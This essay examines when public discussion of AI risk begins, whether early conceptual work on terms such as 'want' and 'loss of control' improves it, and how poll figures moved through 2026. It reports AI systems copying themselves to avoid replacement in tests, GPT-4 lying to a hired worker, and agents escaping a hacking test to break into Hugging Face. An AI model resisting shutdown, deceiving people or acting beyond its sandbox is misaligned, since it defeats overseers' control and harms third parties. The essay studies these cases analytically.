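# When public discussion of AI risk begins, and whether early deliberation on conceptual questions improves it

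## What it means for a discussion to begin, and what early deliberation is

AI risk is the possibility that AI systems will cause severe harm, especially catastrophic harm through misuse or a loss of human control. Specialists have argued about it for decades, but it became a subject of mass politics only in the 2020s. Public discussion might go better if someone has already worked out what its main terms mean. Testing this idea requires defining "the discussion began" and "the discussion improved", because each can mean several things.

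### A quarrel over the word "want"

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said at the Royal Institution in London that a chatbot had copied itself onto another server after researchers told it they would replace it with a different version there. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) contrasted his view with that of Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, who holds that an AI could care about its survival only if it had a body, meaning parts that depend on one another and on their surroundings, and that can fail. When the magazine asked Hinton for his argument, he said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will see that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

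Both men could be right. Hinton is talking about survival as a means to an assigned end, and Di Paolo about a being with something of its own at stake. A chatbot might pursue survival as a means with nothing of its own at stake, so this part of their disagreement is about a word. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, for example, the engineer Chin (2026) accepts that AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests and, much like Hinton, explains that a system that is off cannot finish its task, but he denies that the AI "wants to live".

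Conceptual questions are about what a term means or which cases it covers. Philosophers have developed several accounts of what "want" means. According to one, interpretationism, a system has desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and acts rationally. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this test to language models and finds some evidence that they meet it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a software agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Little besides that goal unifies the many conversations the agent had during its day. An interpretationist can therefore credit the agent with a desire, but on Di Paolo's account it cannot have one.

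The word "survive" is also unclear when applied to a model. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes work that lists what a model's "self" might be, including a single running instance, the weights (the stored numbers that training produces), the persona, or a whole lineage of models. If an instance copies its weights to a new server, the weights survive, but the copying does nothing to keep that instance running.

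Empirical questions are about what is the case, such as how often AI systems resist shutdown and under what conditions. Hinton said his story relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published documentation for its Claude 4 models. The magazine compared the story with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In Apollo's test, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. Chin reports that OpenAI's model o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests in which it had a strong goal and faced replacement.

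Even that may not be evidence of a hidden aim. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a comparison in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model wavers there too, wavering between a task and a shutdown order may show only that it had contradictory instructions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic review so far, rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence was weak mostly because the test settings were artificial and may not predict what a system does in ordinary use.

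Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom the magazine also interviewed, disagrees with Hinton on this empirical point. She doubts that intelligent agents reason as his argument requires, since a person sent to fetch coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world. She and Hinton would still disagree about this whatever definition of "want" they agreed on.

Value questions are about what is desirable or what people ought to do. One example is whether it would be wrong to switch the chatbot off. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that one important account of harm is based on the satisfaction of desires, so an answer about what "desire" means can have moral consequences. Another example is how much precaution a weakly plausible danger deserves. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in testing because a loss of control could be irreversible, while the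 gaps in the evidence can be filled. Someone could accept every rating in their review and still weigh those stakes differently.

Most real disputes mix the three kinds of question, and the conceptual part often has to come first. Summerfield and colleagues describe attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers had not agreed on what would count as language, and relied on recognising it when they saw it. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without knowing it.

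### AI risk, loss of control and existential risk

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two pathways in discussions of the gravest AI risks. In one, people misuse AI, for instance to build a biological weapon, or have accidents with it. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This can happen actively, when a system works around human oversight, or passively, when people hand over so many decisions, or such opaque ones, that oversight becomes impractical. Loss of control differs from misalignment, the pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend, because sufficient safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control. Apollo Research found that some published definitions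 of loss of control implicitly cover failures already occurring in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Two people who agree about which events have occurred can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A worldwide dictatorship that AI kept in power permanently could meet this definition without killing anyone. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, since most of the argument about AI concerns extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), where Bostrom worked, conceded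 that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it. The broader sense is more useful for a debate that also covers permanent loss of control, provided speakers say which sense they mean.

### When a discussion begins

Public discussion is argument about an issue among people outside the specialist community, in the media, politics and everyday talk. It begins when the issue gains sustained attention in a given audience, so a burst of headlines that fades within a week does not count.

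When a public discussion begins, attention, concern and deliberation might each rise. Researchers can measure attention by counting articles, broadcasts and speeches in parliament. Concern is a state of mind, usually measured with surveys that ask people how worried they are. Deliberation is discussion in which participants weigh reasons and evidence on several sides before they judge, and measuring it requires reading or listening to what they said. The three do not always rise together. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out, and had lied to him about being a robot. One studio audience gasped. Quanta Magazine points out that Harari left out that researchers had told the model to hire a human and had given it an account to use. The story brought attention and probably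 concern, but listeners who did not know about the instructions could not weigh what the lie showed.

Discussion also begins at different times for different audiences. Specialists may argue for years in papers and at conferences before officials hold a hearing, and officials may act before most citizens have heard of the issue. Hinton's argument about subgoals was new to many of his listeners in 2025, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made it in a 2008 paper.

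Deliberation on a concept is early if it happens before discussion begins among the people whose later argument it should improve. For example, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary from a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has an entry on loss of control. The glossary found no definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature, so it built one from the ordinary meaning of "control". This was late by the standards of English-speaking specialists, but it could still be early for Chinese readers who had yet to argue about the subject. Starting sooner has a drawback, since people then know less about the technology.

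### What a better discussion would be

A discussion has improved if its participants know more about the subject, respond to one another's reasons, move from disagreeing about words to disagreeing about substance, and reach decisions they can defend to people who did not take part. They do not have to agree. Two citizens have had a good discussion if they can now say exactly which fact or value divides them, even if they disagree more than when they began.

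Some of this is measurable. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index, which is based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should argue about norms. Coders split a debate into speeches, pick out those that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be decided, and code each of them in seven categories. The paper tries the index on a February 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues, which contained 56 such speeches.

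| Category | Lowest code | Highest code | The 1998 debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Speaker suffers a disruptive interruption | Speaker can take part normally | Highest code throughout |
| Level of justification | No reason for the demand | Two or more complete reasons | All levels occurred |
| Content of justification | Appeal to a group's interests | Appeal to the common good | Group interests in every speech, the common good in some |
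| Respect for groups | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark | No disrespect |
| Respect for others' demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark | Full range |
| Respect for counterarguments | Speaker ignores them | Speaker acknowledges their worth | Full range |
| Constructive politics | Speaker holds to a fixed position | Speaker offers a compromise | Lowest code throughout |

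The codes for justification illustrate the method best. One member demanded continued support for a programme without giving a reason and scored 0. Another asked for separate taxation of men and women because it would help abused women find the courage to leave home, and scored 2 for completely linking the proposal to its benefit. Two coders working independently agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. Their agreement on the level of justification was lower, at 73%, which is unsurprising because this category depends most on a coder's own judgement.

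The index measures whether people give reasons and answer one another, not whether what they say is true. Its developers left out sincerity because nobody can observe it, and they did not assume that better discourse leads to better outcomes. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research on deliberation has produced no threshold for high or low quality, so comparing debates is safer than judging one alone. Debates should not be held to a standard of perfection, since Bächtiger, Steenbergen and colleagues (2010) report that near-ideal deliberation is rare, although groups sometimes do surprisingly well.

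The index has a more serious gap for work on concepts. Coders treat a clarifying question as irrelevant because it makes no demand. A member of parliament who stopped a debate on AI to ask what "loss of control" covers would add nothing to the score, even if the question ended an hour of confusion over the term. Finding out whether early conceptual work helps requires other measures alongside the index, such as tests of knowledge or a count of how often speakers use one word in two senses.

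### The hypothesis as a chain

The claim that early deliberation on concepts improves later discussion is really four claims in sequence:

1. Somebody works out useful distinctions early.
2. The distinctions reach the people who later argue.
3. Those people use them.
4. Their judgements or decisions improve as a result.

Any of these links can fail. Early work may draw the wrong distinctions, or draw them for a technology that turns out differently. Good distinctions may stay in journals that no legislator or reporter reads. The dispute over "want" shows how the third link can fail. Hinton clearly knew the subgoal argument, which doesn't assume a wish to live, and he gave it when the magazine asked. Yet Quanta Magazine also quotes him concluding that these systems "want to survive like we do", which blurs the difference between surviving as a means to a goal and an animal's will to live.

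The last link can fail even when everyone speaks precisely, because some decisions do not depend on the disputed word. Mitchell, who rejects talk of a survival instinct, also says that an AI system with access to a person's bank account could do catastrophic damage while only playing a role. A regulator deciding whether to allow such access may get little help from a theory of desire.

If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about two times in five. Each link also needs different evidence. Dated documents can establish that a distinction existed early, citations, briefings or borrowed wording in a law can show that it travelled, and transcripts can show whether speakers used it. Showing that the distinction improved anything requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, and a country or profession that thinks carefully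 beforehand may well have argued carefully anyway.

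## When public discussion of AI risk began, and what set it off

Scientists have told the public since at least 1951 that machines might escape human control, but the subject did not hold a wide audience's attention until 2023. That delay makes AI a useful case for studying what starts public discussion.

### Seventy years of warnings

In May 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a BBC radio talk that a machine able to think might think better than people. Even if people kept control, say by cutting the power at the right moments, he thought the experience would humble the whole species. In a lecture from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), warned in *Science* that a machine may act too fast for its operators to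 intervene, so they must be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still.

Turing spoke on national radio and Wiener wrote in one of the most widely read scientific journals, so obscurity alone does not explain the quiet that followed. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz searched the New York Times from January 1986 to June 2016 for articles on AI, and paid crowd workers to label the paragraphs for optimism, pessimism and particular hopes and fears. Coverage fell in the late 1980s, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and rose sharply after 2009. Optimism outweighed pessimism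 throughout, but the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level by the end of the period. The study covers only one newspaper, but it suggests that the worry was spreading well before chatbots.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the argument to general readers. It became a bestseller, and within a year Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had publicly voiced concern. Few citizens shared their concern. When YouGov asked Britons in 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, 5% chose robots or AI.

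OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Officials reacted within days. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said he wanted people to be reassured that the government was looking at the matter carefully.

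In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10, while company and university writers co-wrote the other four. This was a change from the 1980s and 1990s, when Swedish voters followed their parties' views on computers and robots.

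The three coders also recorded whether risk was part of an article's core argument and, if so, whether the writer meant a concrete, present problem or a hypothetical or existential one. From 2022 the emphasis shifted towards present problems, although the international headlines of 2023 were largely about extinction. The sample is small, and Bruinsma and colleagues call their findings preliminary, but the findings are consistent with specialists starting the debate in the press and politicians joining later.

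### What the public thought

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the whole series:

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern outweighs excitement | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
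| Both in equal measure | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Excitement outweighs concern | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the change happened between two Pew surveys, one in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the next at the start of August 2023. The months between them included the first mass use of ChatGPT, the release of a stronger model (GPT-4), both open letters and a great deal of press coverage. The surveys cannot separate the effects of these events, but they do show that ChatGPT's release had not moved opinion within two weeks.

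The overall concerned share has stayed flat since 2023, but it has moved in opposite directions among younger and older adults. Among adults under 30, the concerned share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

Pew's question is about daily life, so it measures general unease better than fear of catastrophe. The British question about causes of human extinction comes closer to measuring that fear, and the answers to it changed in the same period. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the share choosing AI as a cause rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in the weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement, while no other cause on the list was chosen more often than before. Support for government contingency plans against threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. But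 Britons were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, and nuclear war, at 55%, remained far ahead of AI.

After that first jump, fear of extinction levelled off for a while. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% gave one of the two most worried answers. In November YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43% gave one of those answers. The wording might have suggested the idea to respondents, so YouGov also tried a version that did not assume AI could end humanity. The result was almost the same, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 10% thought it impossible.

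At least eight national polls in the United States covered AI between mid-September and mid-October 2026, and their headline figures for the gravest risks ranged from about a third of the public to about three-quarters. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Shortly afterwards, 33% of respondents to a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos said the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI was high (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

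A third poll, by Politico, explains the gap because it offered respondents several grades of risk. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The top two grades add up to 37%, close to the ABC figure. Adding the third gives 63%, close to the 62% of voters who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, as reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The polls probably reflect the same opinions. About a third of Americans think the danger is large, and roughly another quarter think it is moderate.

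Two more polls from September asked about concerns other than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers worry about AI models acting on their own, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers AI's effect on society.

| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
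| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worry about it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% concerned |
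| Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | Six days to 5 October | 3,526 registered voters | AI getting out of control and risking humankind's future | 62% say it could |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October | Adults nationwide | Human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Comparing differently worded polls over time is just as unreliable. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of 1,001 voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, in a July 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. In September 2026, 55% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be good and 13% that it would be bad. The 17-point gap doesn't show that support fell, because the question, the population and the available answers all differed. The older figure does show that a large majority of voters already favoured slowing AI development three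 years before the events of summer 2026.

There is little doubt that American opinion of AI leans negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one, although many people chose a middle answer when one was available. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

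People can report this kind of concern when asked, yet seldom think about or discuss it. Before the events of 2026, 75% of Britons told YouGov, when asked directly, that they were concerned AI could eventually threaten humanity. But in November 2023, during the international AI Safety Summit in Britain and a run of apocalyptic front pages, only 18% said that survival was their first thought when AI came up, and half thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes these figures as essentially unchanged since the previous wave.

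### How an issue takes off

Political scientists and sociologists have several models of how a problem that has existed for years suddenly becomes a public issue. The economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in 1972, with the environment as his main example. At first experts know about a problem and the public does not. Some event then alarms people, who believe for a while that society can solve the problem if it tries. Next they learn what sacrifices a solution would require, often from them. Interest fades, and another issue takes its place. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before the cycle began, because the agencies and programmes founded during the excitement still operate. Downs thought the cycle happens to problems that most people do not suffer from directly and that soon stop being exciting.

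John Kingdon (1984), who studied government rather than the public, distinguished three streams that run largely independently: problems that officials notice, policies that specialists draft and refine, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A proposal becomes law when the streams meet. A crisis or a change of government opens a window, and someone who has been promoting a proposal for years attaches it to a current problem. Windows close quickly, so a proposal that nobody has drafted when one opens usually comes too late.

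Thomas Birkland (1997) studied crises such as earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, which he called focusing events. In his account, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. These events affected policy more where an organised community of experts or advocates was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation for earthquakes, but far fewer did so for hurricanes.

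These models do not explain why similar publics can react so differently to similar news. The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed an answer in 1978. In his model, everyone has a threshold, which is the number of other people who must join in before they will. Suppose 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

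If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still riot, but no one would join a single rioter, so the riot would end with one participant. The crowd's average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people have joined at one step, F(n) will have joined at the next, and the process stops when F(n) = n. In the first crowd, F(n) = n + 1 for every n below 100, so the process continues until everyone has joined. In the second crowd, F(1) = 1, so it stops after one person has joined. But if any one of the other 99 people joined for some private reason, the count would reach two and everyone else would follow.

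Speaking up about an unpopular worry works in much the same way. An engineer may be willing to call a technology dangerous in public only after five respected colleagues have done so. Two professions might be similarly worried in private, even though everyone in one talks about it and almost no one in the other does. Public discussion can therefore start suddenly without any rise in concern, or fail to start even when concern is high.

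### Fire alarms and warning shots

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, applied a similar idea in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in forms. The smoke was reported by 75% of those who sat alone, but by only 10% of those who sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who ignored it.

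Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm both warns people of a possible fire and lets them leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that the others heard it too. He argued that AGI would come without any such signal. Each advance would impress some experts but not others, and people who waited for agreement before taking the danger seriously would wait until it was too late.

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, answered Yudkowsky in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that embarrassment paralyses people as thoroughly as the smoke experiment suggests. She argued that groups often act on serious dangers without one unmistakable signal, because evidence accumulates and people talk to one another. Reports, surveys and statements by respected people can each make it a little easier to voice a concern. In Granovetter's terms, Yudkowsky was looking for one event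 that would push everyone past their thresholds, while Grace pointed to many small events that each bring in a few more people. Events in 2023 support her view more than his. The open letters showed researchers that hundreds of their colleagues would publicly sign their names to the concern, even though AGI had not arrived and no alarm had gone off.

A warning shot is an AI failure short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real. Since 2023 some writers on AI governance have preferred the wider term "risk awareness moment", meaning a point after which an audience is so concerned about extreme risks that drastic countermeasures become possible. An accident, a book or a film might bring one about. Awareness might also build gradually, or never reach some audiences. Which audience matters depends on the countermeasure. An agreement between laboratories may require only their leaders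 to be concerned, while national regulation requires concern among officials and perhaps voters.

Awareness of AI risk makes action possible but does not make it likely. Adequate measures may be too hard to put in place in the time left, particularly if people become frightened enough to act only once AI systems are very capable. People who realize how powerful AI could be may decide that its benefits justify the risk. Even if all governments want restraint, they may fail to agree on it because each has reason to fear that another will break the agreement.

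In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht goes further and doubts that useful shocks will come at all. He compares people who count on them to France in the 1930s. The rise of Nazi Germany alarmed the French, but they responded by finishing the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications designed for the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went around it.

His first reason is that good safeguards stop the small, clumsy misuses that might have served as warnings. The first harm to get past them may then be very large and caused by a determined group. Near-misses, such as a dangerous model that testers catch in time, rarely make national headlines. Job losses may come too gradually to make news in any single month. AI's role in a shock may also go unrecognised. An attack on computer networks looks much the same whether or not the hackers used AI, and investigators may need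 years to trace the origin of a pathogen, by which time politicians have moved on.

Finally, Leicht worries that the wrong shock may come first. A deepfake that causes a market panic would bring in one set of experts and remedies, and a wave of redundancies would bring in unions and employers. Once parties have taken positions and laws have passed, a later and more relevant shock will have less effect.

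All this is a stronger argument against waiting for a shock than against preparing for one. Leicht himself suggests investing in ways to identify AI's part in a harm quickly, while people are still paying attention, and building early alliances with groups, such as unions, that a shock might make more influential. Kingdon and Birkland would both expect this to help, since people with a proposal ready have an advantage when a policy window opens. Preparation should also include work on concepts, because an official who already knows what would count as a loss of control can tell much sooner whether one has happened.

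### July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could hack. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents were involved, of which about 700 joined the attack.

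That same summer, AI company staff issued a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI was on a path to wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed that development needed pacing.

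The break-in meets most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. But it harmed one company rather than an identifiable group of citizens, and the facts came out piecemeal over six weeks, so the public and officials did not learn the whole story at once.

The incident also contradicted two of Leicht's expectations. AI's role in the attack on a computer network became known within days, probably because the developer could examine its own agents' activity, whereas a criminal gang would have had no reason to help. The incident also became national news despite causing limited damage. Quinnipiac University pollsters introduced their results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

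Attention seems to have risen most in September, after the insiders' statements. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had been following reports of the big AI developers' appeals for slower progress and closer oversight. Politico was polling the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and CBS, Reuters and The Economist followed within a week. This evidence is indirect because pollsters also follow the news, and a weekly count of articles would be better evidence. Still, the timing fits the statements as a cause better than the break-in, which had been public for almost two months.

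Opinion moved much less. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. The rise may be chance, because the margin of error is 3 points on the September figure and about 4 on the difference, if the August sample was of similar size. Quinnipiac asked over a longer period, from March to late September, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the results hardly changed. In the latest poll, 53% said more harm and 34% said more good. The strongest evidence comes from the question about AI getting out of control and risking humankind's future. In October 2026, 62% of voters agreed, roughly the same share as in August 2025, before the break-in, the resignation and the essay.

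Other poll measures did rise, though mostly over longer periods. In December 2025, well before the summer's events, Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. The share of voters who think the government should not use AI to pick targets for military strikes rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly four in ten Americans believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years of improving attitudes.

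YouGov's analysts saw faster change. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* makes a similar claim for Britain after a week of warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Because these figures span three years, they don't show how much the summer contributed. People who were already uneasy may have become more so, which would show up in answers about how serious the risks are but not in answers about whether AI could get out of control. The summer therefore probably had a small effect on opinion, and it may have changed how worried people were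 more than how many were worried.

This makes it hard to say whether incidents or insiders did more to change opinion. Both Reuters/Ipsos readings of AI's impact on society came after the break-in had become public, so if anything caused the 3-point difference between them, it was the late-August reports and the September statements. Any effect the break-in had in July would already be in the August figure. Pew's survey ended on 28 June, two weeks before the attack began. Repeating its question could show the summer's overall effect, but it could not separate the causes either. The causes may also be linked, because the break-in may have persuaded some insiders to speak.

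The polls offer one clue about what each contributed. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. The break-in had shown the hacking danger in practice, while people had to take someone's word for the danger of extinction. They do not readily take the word of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. An executive's warning about his own product is striking enough to make news but may persuade few people who did not already agree. Bruinsma and colleagues recount long-standing research on news coverage suggesting that the press has more influence on which issues people think about than on what they conclude.

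Granovetter's model explains the insiders' behavior better than the public's. Amodei, Altman and Musk took similar positions within days of each other, which suggests that each had been closer to speaking out than his earlier silence implied. Most citizens had told pollsters three years earlier that they wanted AI to slow down, so they needed no cascade. Downs's cycle fits less well. The level of concern Pew measured did not fall back after 2023, perhaps because AI keeps producing news, whereas Downs described problems that soon stop being exciting.

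Action has so far been modest. At the end of September, six leading AI companies agreed with President Trump on voluntary safety principles, including working with independent auditors, but CNA notes that the agreement states no consequences for companies that don't comply. Congress had passed no AI safety legislation and was due to be away until after the November elections. Trump defended the absence of limits by saying that the United States would otherwise fall behind China. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and there were several proposals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, but the political conditions for action were missing. Trump's argument is also an example of the third obstacle to acting on awareness, the fear that a rival will not hold back.

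## How unclear concepts damage the debate

By 2026 concern about AI was widespread, but two people who share or dispute a concern may not have the same danger in mind. The philosopher James Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), explained why new technology often causes this confusion. Computers let people do things they could not do before, so nobody had rules for doing them. Moor called this gap a policy vacuum. He argued that applying an existing moral theory usually won't fill it, because a "conceptual muddle" often underlies the missing policy.

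His example was a law to protect computer programs. A program might be the expression of an idea, like a novel, which copyright traditionally protects. It might also be a process, which patents protect, or an algorithm, which nobody can own. Lawmakers also have to decide whether the version a machine reads is a copy of the version a person reads. Until they settle these questions, they cannot say what a software pirate has taken, or even when two programs are the same. Stealing computers from an office raises no such difficulty, since the law of theft already covers it.

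The term "loss of control" has a similar problem. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents counts as a loss of control only if the term covers escapes that the developer later contains.

### A test for verbal disputes

Moor showed that muddles exist, but people in an argument also need a way to recognise one. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who disagree about the answer have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

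Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and have the parties look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. Two people who dispute whether a defendant is a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, so their dispute is not merely verbal. If the dispute is over whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to disagree about once they drop "planet". For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with numbered terms, one for each definition, and asking whether any disagreement remains. The test can fail for very basic words such as "good", because the language may have no other way to state the issue.

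The test is useful for a question that experts are often asked, and that five of them answered in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Suppose Anna answers no, meaning that AI will not kill everyone. Ben answers yes, meaning that people will gradually hand their influence over society to machines and never get it back. Someone then bans the word "existential" and asks each for probabilities over this century. The table gives Anna's answers and two sets of answers that Ben might give.

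| Claim | Anna | Ben, if the dispute is verbal | Ben, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills every human being | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| People lose most of their influence to AI | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| If they lose it, they can never regain it | 10% | 10% | 90% |

In the first set of answers, Ben and Anna both put the chance of a permanent loss of influence at 3%, and they gave opposite answers only because they used "existential" differently. In the second set, Ben puts that chance at 27%, so they disagree about the risk itself and can investigate whether institutions that come to depend on machines can regain control of decisions.

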